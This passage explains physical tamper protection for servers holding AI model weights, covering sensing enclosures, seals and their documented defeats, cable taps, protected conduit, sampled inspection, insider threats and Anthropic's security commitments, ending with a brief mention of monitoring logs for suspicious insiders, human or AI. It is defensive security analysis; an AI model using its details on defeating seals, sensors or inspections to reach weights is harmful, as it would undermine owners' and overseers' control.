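3. At each start-up it measures the envelope again, giving X′, and computes W ⊕ X′. The result is C with errors wherever X′ differs from X.
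4. If there are few enough errors, the code corrects them and the device recovers the key. Otherwise the device raises the alarm.

The code must correct errors caused by heat but not those caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues used data from 115 flat covers of a similar design. Ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 129 units, but some readings at 60 °C differed by as much as 1,500 units from their values at 20 °C. Drilling broadened the spread of readings by 787 units, compared with 207 for heating, and the damage was concentrated in a few groups of electrodes. Their code treats heat and drilling as two different levels of noise. In simulation, an attacker who had drilled through the mesh still faced 100 bits of uncertainty about a 306-bit secret, too many to guess.

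That result applies to holes of about 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres. Lasers can make much narrower holes, and Garb and colleagues rely on a thick casing, potting and the width of probing needles to make these useless to an attacker.

The design protects best when the power is off. Once the device has recovered the key, it holds the key in memory, and damaging the envelope no longer erases it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such an enclosure could also check itself actively while running. One complete measurement of the cover takes 50 milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving a key again might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a running server would need active sensors as well.

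### A mesh that spins

Fine meshes are expensive to make and hard to cool. Götte and Scheuermann propose spinning a coarse mesh made from ordinary circuit boards around a stationary computer. An attacker has to work on the mesh while it moves or stop it first.

An accelerometer on the mesh detects braking. At a distance r from the axis and a rotation speed ω, it measures an acceleration of

a = ω²r.

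At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis measures more than 100 times gravity. Halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor can detect. A person could not survive turning with the mesh at that speed, so the attacker would need a robot. To keep a tool over the same 5-millimetre spot for ten seconds, the robot would have to match the mesh's speed to within 0.05 revolutions per minute.

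Their prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the moving circuit, and an infrared link carried its data. The prototype exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute, but it vibrated, so they had to clamp it to a workbench. The accelerometer's readings closely matched the formula except at very low speed, where errors reached 8%.

These tests suggest that the device can detect braking. They do not measure how long it would withstand an attack, and Götte and Scheuermann say the mesh itself still needed work. The shaft is the obvious weak point because it passes through the mesh, which moves slowly near the axis. A second spinning disc inside could cover the gap, but it would add another moving part.

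### Radio sensing inside a server case

A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which becomes awkward for a full-sized server. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside the metal case. Radio waves bounce off everything in the case before reaching the receiver, so inserting even a thin needle changes the signal. A computer compares the signal with a reference recorded when the server was known to be intact. If a is the current signal strength at one frequency and b is the reference, the difference is

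d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²).

The value d is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. The system averages d over many frequencies and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

In the main experiment, a robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres in a running Dell server for ten days while the processor's workload varied. Fans and heat also changed the signal, so the researchers first took 300 readings without an attack and discarded the 30% of frequencies at which the signal varied most. With the threshold set to give no false alarms, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

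Those rates exclude a region of the server that the antennas covered poorly. A needle could enter the server at 170 positions, and the researchers tested only those outside that region. The method also works badly close to the walls, and the server's main board lies near the bottom of the case, so an attack from below might go unnoticed. More antennas could help. The researchers did not test plastic tools or an attacker who knew how the system worked.

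Sensing is also slower than with a mesh. A single reading took about 250 milliseconds with the laboratory equipment and 700 with the cheap radios. The prototype averaged ten consecutive readings, which would take about 2.5 and 7 seconds at those speeds.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) addressed two further problems in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. The original system used 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which regulators might not allow, and a determined attacker could build a copy of the server to learn how to fake its signal. In a desktop computer, the system detected a thinner needle at all 250 positions when it used the full 7 gigahertz, but missed it at 77.2% of them when it used only 20 megahertz at a favourable frequency.

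The remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer can switch to change how the waves bounce. Across 50 random settings, the share of needles missed at that frequency ranged from 36% to 70%, so detection depends heavily on the setting. The defender can also change the settings unpredictably, which makes the correct signal harder to fake.

### Building an enclosure for AI accelerators

Each of these prototypes protected much less computing power than a large AI model needs, and heat is the first obstacle. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a conventional potted module with a surface 5 centimetres square can shed about 30 watts, while an ordinary processor cooler could remove about 600. A data-centre accelerator can draw around 1,000 watts. The area needed to conduct heat through a layer is

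area = P × thickness / (k × ΔT),

where P is the power, k the material's thermal conductivity and ΔT the temperature difference across it. With their figures of 5 millimetres of thermally conductive epoxy, a k of 1 watt per metre per kelvin and a difference of 60 °C, 1,000 watts needs about 830 square centimetres, a square 29 centimetres on each side. Eight accelerators would need eight such squares, with the heat spread evenly over all of them.

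The alternative is to let air or liquid through the boundary. The spinning mesh can have gaps for airflow, as long as it sweeps over every part of the server once per turn. Liquid cooling needs only a few narrow pipes, but each is a hole in the enclosure. The designer can give the pipes sharp bends, surround them with mesh and treat a sudden loss of coolant as tampering.

The enclosure also needs openings for cables. Conventional modules route power and data along a winding path between layers of mesh, which suits a few slow wires better than the thick bundles that connect accelerators. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries around a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. A small boundary leaves more connections outside, so the accelerator has to encrypt more traffic at full speed. Some network controllers already encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second. A boundary around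 a rack keeps the fastest connections inside but encloses many more parts that can fail.

If each of 72 accelerators in a rack needed a repair once every five years, someone would have to open the rack about every 25 days. For each repair, the owner would have to withdraw the key and inspect the rack before restoring the key. Otherwise, the owner would have to leave failed parts in place and accept reduced capacity. Opening a potted enclosure destroys it. The spinning module can be taken apart for repair, and Götte and Scheuermann propose that the operator give a trusted technician a cryptographic token that permits a shutdown only during a set period.

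### False alarms across a fleet

If each server's sensor raises a false alarm once every ten years on average, the owner of 10,000 servers would see about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day, though the owner of one server may never see any. The published experiments are too short to rule out much higher rates. Seeing no false alarms in ten days on one server is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every three or four days. Staat and colleagues' test is even weaker evidence, because they chose the alarm threshold to exclude false alarms in the same data.

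When a false alarm erases model weights, it interrupts service, but the owner can keep another copy and reload the server after an inspection. If the design permanently disables the accelerator, the owner also loses the hardware. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the service can also set off the alarms on purpose. Raising the detection threshold reduces these losses but lets more real intrusions go undetected.

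Götte and Scheuermann suggest keeping a spare module running without any secrets. When a module shows early signs of failure, such as a worn bearing, it transfers its secrets to the spare and deletes its own copy. This avoids an interruption, but an attacker who has tampered with the spare could fake those signs to trigger the transfer. The owner should therefore inspect the spare as thoroughly as the server it replaces.

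### Weights left in working memory

Erasing the storage key does not erase the plaintext weights already in the accelerators' memory. An attacker could still read those weights if the server kept running, or if they reached the memory soon after it lost power.

The response therefore must also stop the processors and clear the working memory. The minimum time to overwrite memory is its size divided by its write speed. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes that can write 8 terabytes per second needs about 24 milliseconds, and several accelerators can do this in parallel. That is fast enough to finish before an attacker can drill through the enclosure, but overwriting needs power and a working processor. If the attacker cuts the power first, the weights stay in memory until they fade.

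Encrypting the accelerators' working memory, as confidential computing does for a server's main memory, would make the response much faster, because erasing the short key inside the processor would immediately make the encrypted memory unreadable. Small amounts of plaintext would remain in the processor's caches and registers. The owner can test the erasure by triggering it on a sample server while a model is running, both warm and chilled, and then trying to recover the weights.

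## Seals, guarded cables and inspection

A data centre has thousands of lids, rack doors and cable runs outside any sensing enclosure. Owners protect most of these with seals, conduit and inspection. These measures cannot erase a key, but they help an owner decide whether a server is secure enough to receive one.

### A seal and its procedure

A seal is a part that an attacker must damage or visibly change to open what it closes. It can be as weak as a strip of tape or a plastic strap. Johnston (2006) explains in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* that seals only record that someone got in, unlike locks, which are meant to keep people out.

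Anyone can cut the seal off a server's lid, but the next inspector will see that it is missing. Johnston therefore counts a seal as defeated only if the attacker removes it and reseals the container undetected, with the original seal or a counterfeit. A seal's protection thus depends on the inspector, and *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006), a presentation by his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes defeating seals as "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware".

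A seal without a procedure for using it provides little evidence. For the sealed server, the procedure could have five stages:

1. The owner buys seals with unique serial numbers and locks up the unused ones.
2. A clerk records which seal belongs on which server, in a list that the technicians who open the servers cannot change.
3. A trained technician applies the seal where nobody can open the lid without removing it.
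4. An inspector compares the serial number with the list, examines the seal for signs of attack and reports anything odd.
5. Whoever removes the seal destroys it, so that nobody can use its parts to make a replacement.

Appel (2011), in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, lists eight similar conditions and considers seals likely to fail if any condition is not met. The last one, which is easy to forget, is that someone must act when an inspector reports an anomaly.

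Most cheap seals show tampering by breaking. The owner identifies each one by its number, so an attacker who can buy or print a seal with the same number can replace the broken one. Other seals have a random pattern that inspectors compare with a stored image. One example is the COBRA seal, which nuclear inspectors use to close a loop of fibre-optic cable containing many light-carrying cores. According to the IAEA, closing the seal cuts some at random, and a camera records the pattern of light that comes through the rest. At a later visit, the inspector takes another picture and compares the two.

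The seal's pattern does not exist until the seal closes, so nobody can make a matching seal in advance. An attacker would have to copy the pattern afterwards or replace its stored image. An insider who controls the records might be able to replace the image.

### The Los Alamos tests

The most extensive evidence on seals comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory where Johnston's team spent about 15 years attacking them. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported learning to defeat all 94 seals in an early group, most of them in widespread use. An announcement of early results by Los Alamos National Laboratory put the times at between three seconds and two hours. By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 successful attacks, at least one for every seal. These are Johnston's figures for the fastest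 attack on each:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The times are for a well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods. Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it, so a beginner would be slower. But a typical seal on the server's lid would add only a minute or two to a prepared attacker's visit.

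More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat on average. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but the correlation between price and defeat time was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in time. An extra dollar per seal added an average of 0.3 seconds.

The tests do not show how often inspectors notice tampering in general. Johnston's team counted an attack as successful only if it reliably fooled the inspection procedure for that seal, so the total leaves out any attempt that inspectors would have caught. The evidence that inspectors would miss the 393 attacks also varied in strength:

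| Evidence that the attack would go unnoticed | Share of the attacks |
|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the seal's users or inspectors | 7% |
| Less formal tests with them | 7% |
| A demonstration, after which they agreed that the attack would work | 22% |
| A briefing that convinced them | 30% |
| The team's own judgement, with no users available | 34% |

Inspectors or users examined attacked seals in only 14% of cases, or about 55 attacks. The other results rest on opinion, though mostly that of people who relied on the seals and had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

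Johnston judged that 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, which more often meant changing how people install and inspect a seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were more difficult or more expensive. He recommended teaching inspectors the weaknesses of the particular seals they check, showing them several samples of attacked seals and letting them practise. Few organisations had followed such advice. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) that simple changes could often improve a seal dramatically but that users almost never made them.

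Johnston also sees a basic design flaw in ordinary seals, which have to preserve the sign of tampering until an inspector arrives and so give the attacker time to hide it. He prefers "anti-evidence" seals, which store information when they are installed and erase it when someone opens them. The inspector checks that the information is still there. To hide an intrusion, the attacker would have to recreate the erased information instead of concealing damage. An owner can also use the information to confirm that an inspector visited the seal.

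His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of this kind. The designers claim that they are much more secure, but he gives no results of attacks on them. An enclosure that erases a server's identity key works on the same principle, because without the key the server can no longer produce a valid attestation.

### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied how New Jersey used seals on its voting machines without a working procedure for them. The machines in most counties stored their vote-counting software on replaceable memory chips. A lawsuit in 2008 and 2009 revealed that the state intended to rely on seals as the main protection against swapping those chips. The swap took less than seven minutes on a machine without seals. Appel was an expert witness in the case, so he was not neutral, but he demonstrated his main results in front of the judge.

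Poll workers had to cut a seal on election night and write its number on the results form. Only half of a sample of 50 forms from the February 2008 primary had a seal number in the right place. That November, Appel and other observers watched five precincts close their polls. In about half of them, the workers did not know what to do with the seals, and in two, they left the seals on the floor. No county official refused to certify an election over the missing numbers.

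The state responded to criticism by changing the seals. Appel counts six successive schemes, although one may have existed only in a press release. He showed that he could defeat the seals in the second scheme, and the state replaced them. He then spent about two days designing and making tools for the third set, and in court he removed and replaced all of those seals in less than 45 minutes. Judge Linda Feinberg wrote that to her untrained eye most of the seals "appeared unaltered with a few showing minimal damage".

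The fourth scheme put six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston, who also testified, said he had never seen more than three on one system, even in high-security work such as nuclear safeguards. He argued that so many seals reduce security because inspectors cannot give each one enough attention. One new type of adhesive seal was so delicate that the state's elections director ruined nine in a row before finding a usable one. The seals he did apply had gaps in the adhesive that an inspector could have mistaken for tampering.

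In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a procedure covering training, serial numbers and records. The state missed the July deadline and had still not chosen the seals by a hearing in late September. Appel doubted that even a good procedure could protect these machines, because other researchers had found ways to falsify results without opening any sealed part.

Appel's account of when seals can work is a better guide to data centres than the record-keeping of poll workers, who are temporary staff with two hours of general training. He expects seals to be effective when the container is designed for sealing, the time is limited, attackers have limited access, and staff have good reasons to report anomalies. A server in a sealed crate on its way from the factory could meet all these conditions. After three years of running in a hall where technicians come and go, the same server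 is more like the voting machines.

Seals also let a vandal cause disruption without tampering with the hardware inside. Appel points out that someone could cut the seals on voting machines just to cast doubt on an election. In a data centre, a person who cut a hundred seals in one night could force a careful owner to withdraw the keys from a hundred servers.

### What nuclear inspectors do differently

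IAEA safeguards inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They seal containers, hatches and their own monitoring equipment, then leave the seals for months or years in buildings that someone else controls. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. A separate IAEA article, *small device big effect*, gives a figure of over 17,000 for passive seals, which need no power, that year.

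The traditional passive seal, in use since the 1960s, is a coin-sized copper and brass cap that closes a loop of wire. Its inside surfaces carry unique markings, which the agency records before issuing the seal and which are hidden while it is closed. When the seal is no longer needed, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Specialists there open it and compare the markings with the record, so the final decision does not depend on a single inspector who may be tired or working in poor light.

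Heidi Smartt of Sandia National Laboratories told Nuclear Engineering International that the metal in each seal costs perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes about two members of staff and is relatively subjective. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a replacement as a balance between cost, security and usability. The result is an aluminium and polycarbonate seal with unique patterns etched into its parts. An inspector photographs it when attaching it and again at a later visit, and a handheld reader compares the pictures on the spot. The reader also records where, when and by whom each seal was attached and checked, so the record no longer depends on handwritten forms.

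Where nuclear material is difficult to reach, the IAEA often covers a plausible removal route with two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. If each device had an independent 20% chance of missing an intrusion, both would miss it only 4% of the time. Nine seals would improve detection much less if the same kind of attack could defeat them all, or if the same inattentive inspector checked them all.

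Researchers at Sandia have tried to make the inspector's judgement easier. Their prototype seal contains a chemical that irreversibly turns dark brown when damage lets in oxygen. The stain can appear within an hour and is obvious after a day. That is fast enough for inspectors who visit every few months, but it would be far too slow to protect a key.

Johnston found that low-tech methods also defeated the seals used in nuclear applications. An Acronym Institute article criticises the IAEA for adopting seals that US laboratories had developed for domestic use, with only very minor changes. A domestic seal helps an organisation check its own staff, but a safeguards inspector has to consider that the whole site may be cooperating in the deception. A model developer who seals a server in a cloud provider's building is closer to the inspector's position, and should choose seals and keep records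 on that basis.

### Taps and inserted devices

Cables between machines are often easier to reach than the circuits inside the machines. A tap copies the signal on a cable and lets it continue. An inserted device sits in the path, so it can block or alter the traffic as well as copy it, much as the Battering RAM interposer did between a processor and its memory.

A seal across a connector can show that someone unplugged the cable. It gives no evidence about the rest of the cable, where an attacker can fit a tap without touching either end. It also can't reveal an implant that was already inside the plug when the owner sealed it. A conduit extends the evidence along the whole route if inspectors can see the conduit's full length.

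Measuring the signal can help too. To insert a device, an attacker normally has to interrupt the link for a moment, and the machines at both ends can log the interruption. The device may also add a small delay. On a copper cable, a tap changes the electrical properties at one point, and part of any pulse reaching that point is reflected. An instrument called a time-domain reflectometer sends a pulse and times the echo. If v is the speed of the signal in the cable and t is the time until the echo returns, the distance to the change is

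d = v × t / 2.

A signal typically travels along the cable at 200 million metres per second, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from a point 10 metres away. Connectors and sharp bends also cause echoes, so the owner needs a measurement of the intact cable for comparison.

Optical fibre is harder to check in this way. A tap can work by diverting a little of the light, and diverting 1% lowers the received power by only about 0.04 decibels. Unplugging and reconnecting an ordinary fibre connector can change the power by more than that. A careful tap may therefore stay within the normal variation, in which case the owner would have to find it by looking at the cable.

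### Protected distribution systems

Governments have long needed to run unencrypted classified data through corridors and ceilings where not everyone has clearance. A protected distribution system is a cable route for this purpose, guarded by hardened or alarmed conduit and regular inspection. The US rules are in *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), also known as CNSSI 7003, from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). The document emphasises detecting an attempted penetration "in lieu of" preventing one, which CNSS expects to reduce requirements and potentially cost.

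Where the surrounding area is already well controlled, a simple carrier of metal or plastic pipe is enough. Elsewhere, CNSS allows five stronger types:

| Carrier | Main construction requirements | How the owner checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Steel or other iron-based conduit with permanently sealed joints, visible to inspectors | Visual inspections |
| Buried | Conduit normally at least 1 metre underground, also encased in concrete where the threat is medium | Visual inspections of the ground for 5 metres on each side |
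| Suspended | At least 5 metres above ground between buildings, lit at night | Visual inspections |
| Alarmed | Sensors on the carrier or throughout the space around it | Regular alarm tests |
| Continuously viewed | An open field of view | Observation at all hours |

The inspection schedule depends on the classification of the data and the threat level. For Top Secret data in a medium-threat area, someone must visually inspect the route four times a day at random times. A trained inspector also does a technical inspection four times a year, again at random times, which includes opening the junction boxes, checking lock and seal numbers, and using a mirror if necessary to see the hidden sides of the conduit. If the equipment and expertise are available, the installers record the cable's initial electrical profile, and inspectors later compare their measurements with it.

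Alarmed carriers are for routes that inspectors cannot easily see. The alarm must sound in an office that is always staffed, and security forces must be able to respond within 15 minutes. STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), an entry from a US defence security checklist dated June 2026, still applies these rules to cables above suspended ceilings, below raised floors or between walls. WBDG's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) for SIPRNET Communication Systems* (2025) is the US defence construction specification for these systems.

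A modern network can transmit a large file well within these intervals. Four random inspections a day are six hours apart on average, while a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry a terabyte in 20 seconds. If the weights cross that link in plaintext, a tap could capture the whole file long before the next inspection. The 15 minutes allowed for responding to an alarm would also be too long. A hardened conduit that sounds an alarm at the first cut and then takes several minutes to breach could still protect the data, but only if the alarm automatically stops the transmission. CNSS requires owners to decide in advance what to do about the transmission after an alarm, but does not require them to stop it immediately.

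### Guarding the cable or encrypting the link

Encryption protects data wherever along the route an attacker taps it. CNSS prefers approved encryption for connections between sites. It forbids protected distribution systems in areas where nobody controls access, and advises against them where the threat is high or critical. Encryption that authenticates each message lets the receiving machine reject altered traffic.

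| What the attacker does | Sealed connectors | Inspected or alarmed conduit | Encrypted and authenticated link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a device at a connector | An inspector may later find a damaged seal | An alarm or inspection may reveal it, if the conduit covers the connector | The device copies only ciphertext, and the receiver rejects altered messages |
| Taps the middle of the cable | No protection | An alarm or inspection may reveal it | The tap copies only ciphertext, probably unnoticed |
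| Reads plaintext inside a machine at either end | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A guarded cable can reduce the weaknesses that remain in an encrypted link. The owner may never learn of a passive tap, and anyone who later obtains the key can decrypt a recording of the encrypted weights. Encryption also protects data only between the devices that encrypt and decrypt it. If a separate encryption box sits a metre from the server, the cable between them carries plaintext and needs physical protection, as did the unencrypted connection that Drimer and colleagues tapped in the payment terminals.

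In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask for both encryption and a guarded conduit. Traffic from the systems that hold the weights must travel through a protected distribution system whenever it leaves the secure area, even if it is already encrypted and going only to another building. The conduit makes it harder to collect ciphertext, and the encryption protects the weights if someone breaches the conduit unnoticed. For a short run between two buildings on one site, the extra cost is mostly conduit and inspectors' time. Nobody can guard a cable across a continent this way, so long routes depend on encryption.

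### Inspecting a sample

A large owner cannot closely inspect every seal and cable every week, so inspectors may check a random sample. Let f be the share of devices they inspect, p the probability that an inspection of an altered device notices the alteration, and m the number of altered devices. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − f × p)ᵐ.

Suppose the owner has 10,000 devices and inspectors check 5% of them, or 500, with a probability p = 0.8 of detecting an alteration in a device they check. If an attacker has altered one device, the chance of catching it is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. With ten altered devices, the chance of finding at least one is about 34%, and with 100 it is about 98%.

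Sampling is therefore good for exposing mass tampering, such as the removal of usage restrictions from thousands of AI chips. But someone stealing model weights needs to alter only one server, which inspectors would miss 96% of the time.

Repeating the inspection helps if the alteration stays in place. Twelve monthly rounds with fresh random samples would raise the chance of finding one altered server to about 39%, and 17 rounds would raise it to 50%. A thief who finishes in a day faces at most one round. Inspecting every device raises the chance in a single round to 80% but takes 20 times as much work. At ten minutes per device, 10,000 inspections would occupy one person for about 42 working weeks.

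The 98% figure for 100 devices also depends on inspectors' mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the inspectors have never learned to recognise this kind of tampering and would miss it on every device. If they otherwise recognise it reliably, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 falls to about 80%, and enlarging the sample can hardly raise it. Training inspectors with examples of attacked seals, as Johnston recommends, would raise it more.

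False alarms complicate the search for a single tampered server. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of untouched devices, a round of 500 inspections produces about five false reports and an average of 0.04 true ones. Fewer than one report in a hundred would be genuine, and staff who have investigated dozens of harmless marks may stop taking such marks seriously.

An owner can improve these odds by inspecting servers that have been repaired, have shut down without explanation or have had a brief interruption on a network link. The owner can then use random checks mainly to find tampering that left no such trace, as long as nobody who handles the servers learns in advance which ones the inspectors will choose.

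## Skilled insiders with hardware access

A skilled insider is a person with authorised access to the hardware and the knowledge to alter it. Owners cannot keep such people out altogether. According to Uptime Institute's *Managing data center access* (2019), customers, suppliers and facility staff all need to enter even the most sensitive rooms to perform maintenance. A technician who finds out which servers the inspectors will check next can tamper with a different one.

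### What each role can undermine

Several people have lawful business with the sealed server, and each could undermine a different assumption behind its protection.

| Role | What the job allows | Assumption the person can undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Opening servers and replacing parts | An opened lid means an attack |
| Hardware engineer | Studying the design, its test modes and its sensors | The attacker does not know where the protection is weakest |
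| Firmware signer | Approving new firmware | Firmware with a valid signature is safe to run |
| Seal custodian | Storing unused seals and keeping the list of serial numbers | The reference record is correct |
| Inspector | Judging whether a device is intact | Whoever finds tampering will report it |
| Supplier's repair staff | Bringing spare parts and taking away faulty ones | A spare is genuine, and a removed part holds no secrets |

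Seals and sensing enclosures show that someone opened the server, but not why. A technician making a repair has permission to cut the seal, and a careful owner will have removed the key beforehand. If the technician leaves an implant inside, the server is resealed with the implant in place, and the intact new seal helps to hide it. The owner then depends on the inspection done before the key is put back.

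Hardware engineers who design or test tamper sensors learn where the sensors are weakest. They may therefore have already done much of the work of developing an attack, at their employer's expense. Keeping the design secret does not help against the people who made it. Even an engineer who never enters the data centre could pass this knowledge to someone with access.

A firmware signer can affect more servers than any other insider without touching any of them, because every chip will run a malicious release if it carries a valid signature. Attestation can still catch the release, because it changes the server's start-up record and someone has to add the new record to the approved list. Attestation doesn't protect against a signer who also maintains that list.

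A technician who opens a server and replaces its seal cannot change the records to make the new seal appear to be the original. The seal custodian can, but normally has no reason to open a server. The two would therefore have to work together, unless a small site gives both jobs to one person. An inspector may also have no chance to alter a server, but where the owner sends the key only after an inspection, a dishonest inspector can pass an altered machine so that it receives the key.

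Repair staff work for an employer that the hardware's owner does not control. Attestation can detect a replacement board with the wrong identity, but a genuine board with an added component would still pass because its identity is correct. Repair staff also take faulty parts out of the building, so the owner has to be sure that no readable data remains in them.

### Moving trust and narrowing it

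These roles suggest a general objection to tamper protection, which is that it moves trust from one group of people to another without removing it:

1. A device that runs for years needs repairs, updates and inspections, so somebody must have the authority to open it, sign for it or vouch for it.
2. The device can check whether a person has that authority, but not what they intend to do with it.
3. The people with that authority can therefore misuse it, and the secret is only as safe as they are honest.

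The lid switches in early bank modules, for example, moved trust from the maintenance engineers to the bank staff who reloaded the keys.

Defenders of tamper protection can reply that it reduces the number of people who must be trustworthy and increases the number who must collude in a theft. Suppose 200 people can enter a hall where any of them could copy the weights from an unprotected server, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, meaning willing or forced to help an attacker. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If enclosures and encryption leave only ten people able to reach the plaintext, that chance falls to about 10%. If a theft also requires two of those ten, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.4%.

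The reply is convincing only if the owner has counted everyone who could compromise the hardware. An owner who counts the ten people with direct access but forgets the firmware signers, the enclosure's designers and the supplier's repair staff will underestimate the risk. Concentrating authority can also let each remaining person affect more servers. A dishonest firmware signer can change the firmware on all of them, without having to open them one at a time as a technician would. This wider access matters less for model weights, since a single server may already hold the whole file.

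### The two-person rule

The two-person rule can apply to approving a sensitive action as well as to entering a room. If 1% of staff are compromised, independently of one another, both members of a random pair are compromised with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A lone worker is compromised 1 time in 100, so the rule appears to cut the risk a hundredfold. (The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement.)

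That calculation assumes that an honest partner always stops a dishonest one. Let p be the probability that a given person is compromised. Let s be the probability that a compromised person gets past an honest partner, either by recruiting them or by hiding the tampering from them. The chance that a random pair can tamper with the server is then

P = p² + 2p(1 − p)s.

With p = 0.01, small values of s make a large difference:

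| Chance of getting past an honest partner | Chance that a random pair can tamper |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 10% | About 1 in 480 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the pair is no safer than a lone worker, because sending two people nearly doubles the chance that at least one is compromised. Once s exceeds about 0.5%, most of the risk comes from pairs in which one person started out honest. Anderson's guard who cannot tell a repair from sabotage would therefore be a poor second person. When these pairs dominate the risk, halving s by training the second person reduces it about as much as halving p by better vetting.

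Outsiders also recruit insiders. BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), an article from a US law firm, describes criminal groups that approach disgruntled, demoted or recently laid-off workers on LinkedIn and dark-web forums. The groups offer money tied to ransom payments or sales of stolen data, and often supply tools and technical support, so the insider may need less skill than the attack requires. Some groups place their own people inside companies under false identities. A group that has recruited one technician has an obvious reason to try that technician's usual partner next, so the two people's chances of being compromised are far from independent.

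A manager who supervises both technicians can defeat the two-person rule without recruiting either of them. If the manager tells them that an unusual job has approval, they may carry it out in good faith. The relevant probability is then the 1 in 100 chance that the manager is dishonest.

Assigning technicians to visits at random also makes it harder for two who are colluding to reach the server together. If exactly two of 100 technicians are colluding, a random draw would pair them about once in 4,950 visits, because there are 4,950 possible pairs. But the two can arrange to meet at the server whenever they like if technicians can choose or swap their shifts.

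NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who give joint approval, to reduce the risk of collusion, and Thiergart and colleagues repeat this advice in their draft standard. Rotation gives two people less time to become comfortable breaking rules together, but it also means that two people who are already colluding will eventually share a shift. Over 1,000 randomly staffed visits, the two technicians in the example have about an 18% chance of working together at least once. They can do less with that opportunity if they learn only at the last moment who their partner is and which server they will open.

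### The dispute over Anthropic's weights

Commentators on AI security disagree about whether data-centre staff with unlimited access to a cloud rack could extract Anthropic's model weights from it.

Some people doubt that physical access to a server gives insiders access to the data in it, and they cite Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as an example. They say that AWS's Nitro System gives its staff no means of reading customers' data, even for maintenance and even with the highest privileges. These restrictions are built into the hardware, so a manager cannot waive them. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would compromise these claims.

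The critics answer that people with unlimited access to hardware have a very long record of breaking into it. They believe a mildly sophisticated team could extract unencrypted weights from a typical rack while it was running Anthropic's models. Anthropic has published a paper on what data centres would need to stay secure under physical attack, which the critics take as a sign that Anthropic does not think current data centres meet that standard. They accept that the problem can be solved.

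The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. Having no administrator account protects a system from a technician who types commands, but not necessarily from one who attaches probes. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 support the critics' concern about probes, although the researchers did not read a GPU's memory or test AWS's system. The critics base their estimate on the literature and conversations with specialists, not on an attempt to attack a rack like Anthropic's.

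The critics' case also depends heavily on the word "unlimited". A technician on shift has a work order, perhaps a partner, and limited time before someone asks why the server is still off. The case is most plausible if the cloud provider itself turns against its customer, since the provider controls the guards, the cameras and the maintenance schedule. It is much less certain for one technician acting alone. Because the provider could suspend its own two-person rule, a customer who wants protection from the provider's management needs hardware that withstands a long physical attack.

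### Which insiders Anthropic's commitments cover

Anthropic's published commitments do not include protection against sophisticated insiders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

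In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends a much stronger goal for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

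For that stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI. This could expose an engineer who copies files through a company account. It is less likely to expose a cloud provider's technician who alters a circuit board, because that work may not appear in Anthropic's development logs.

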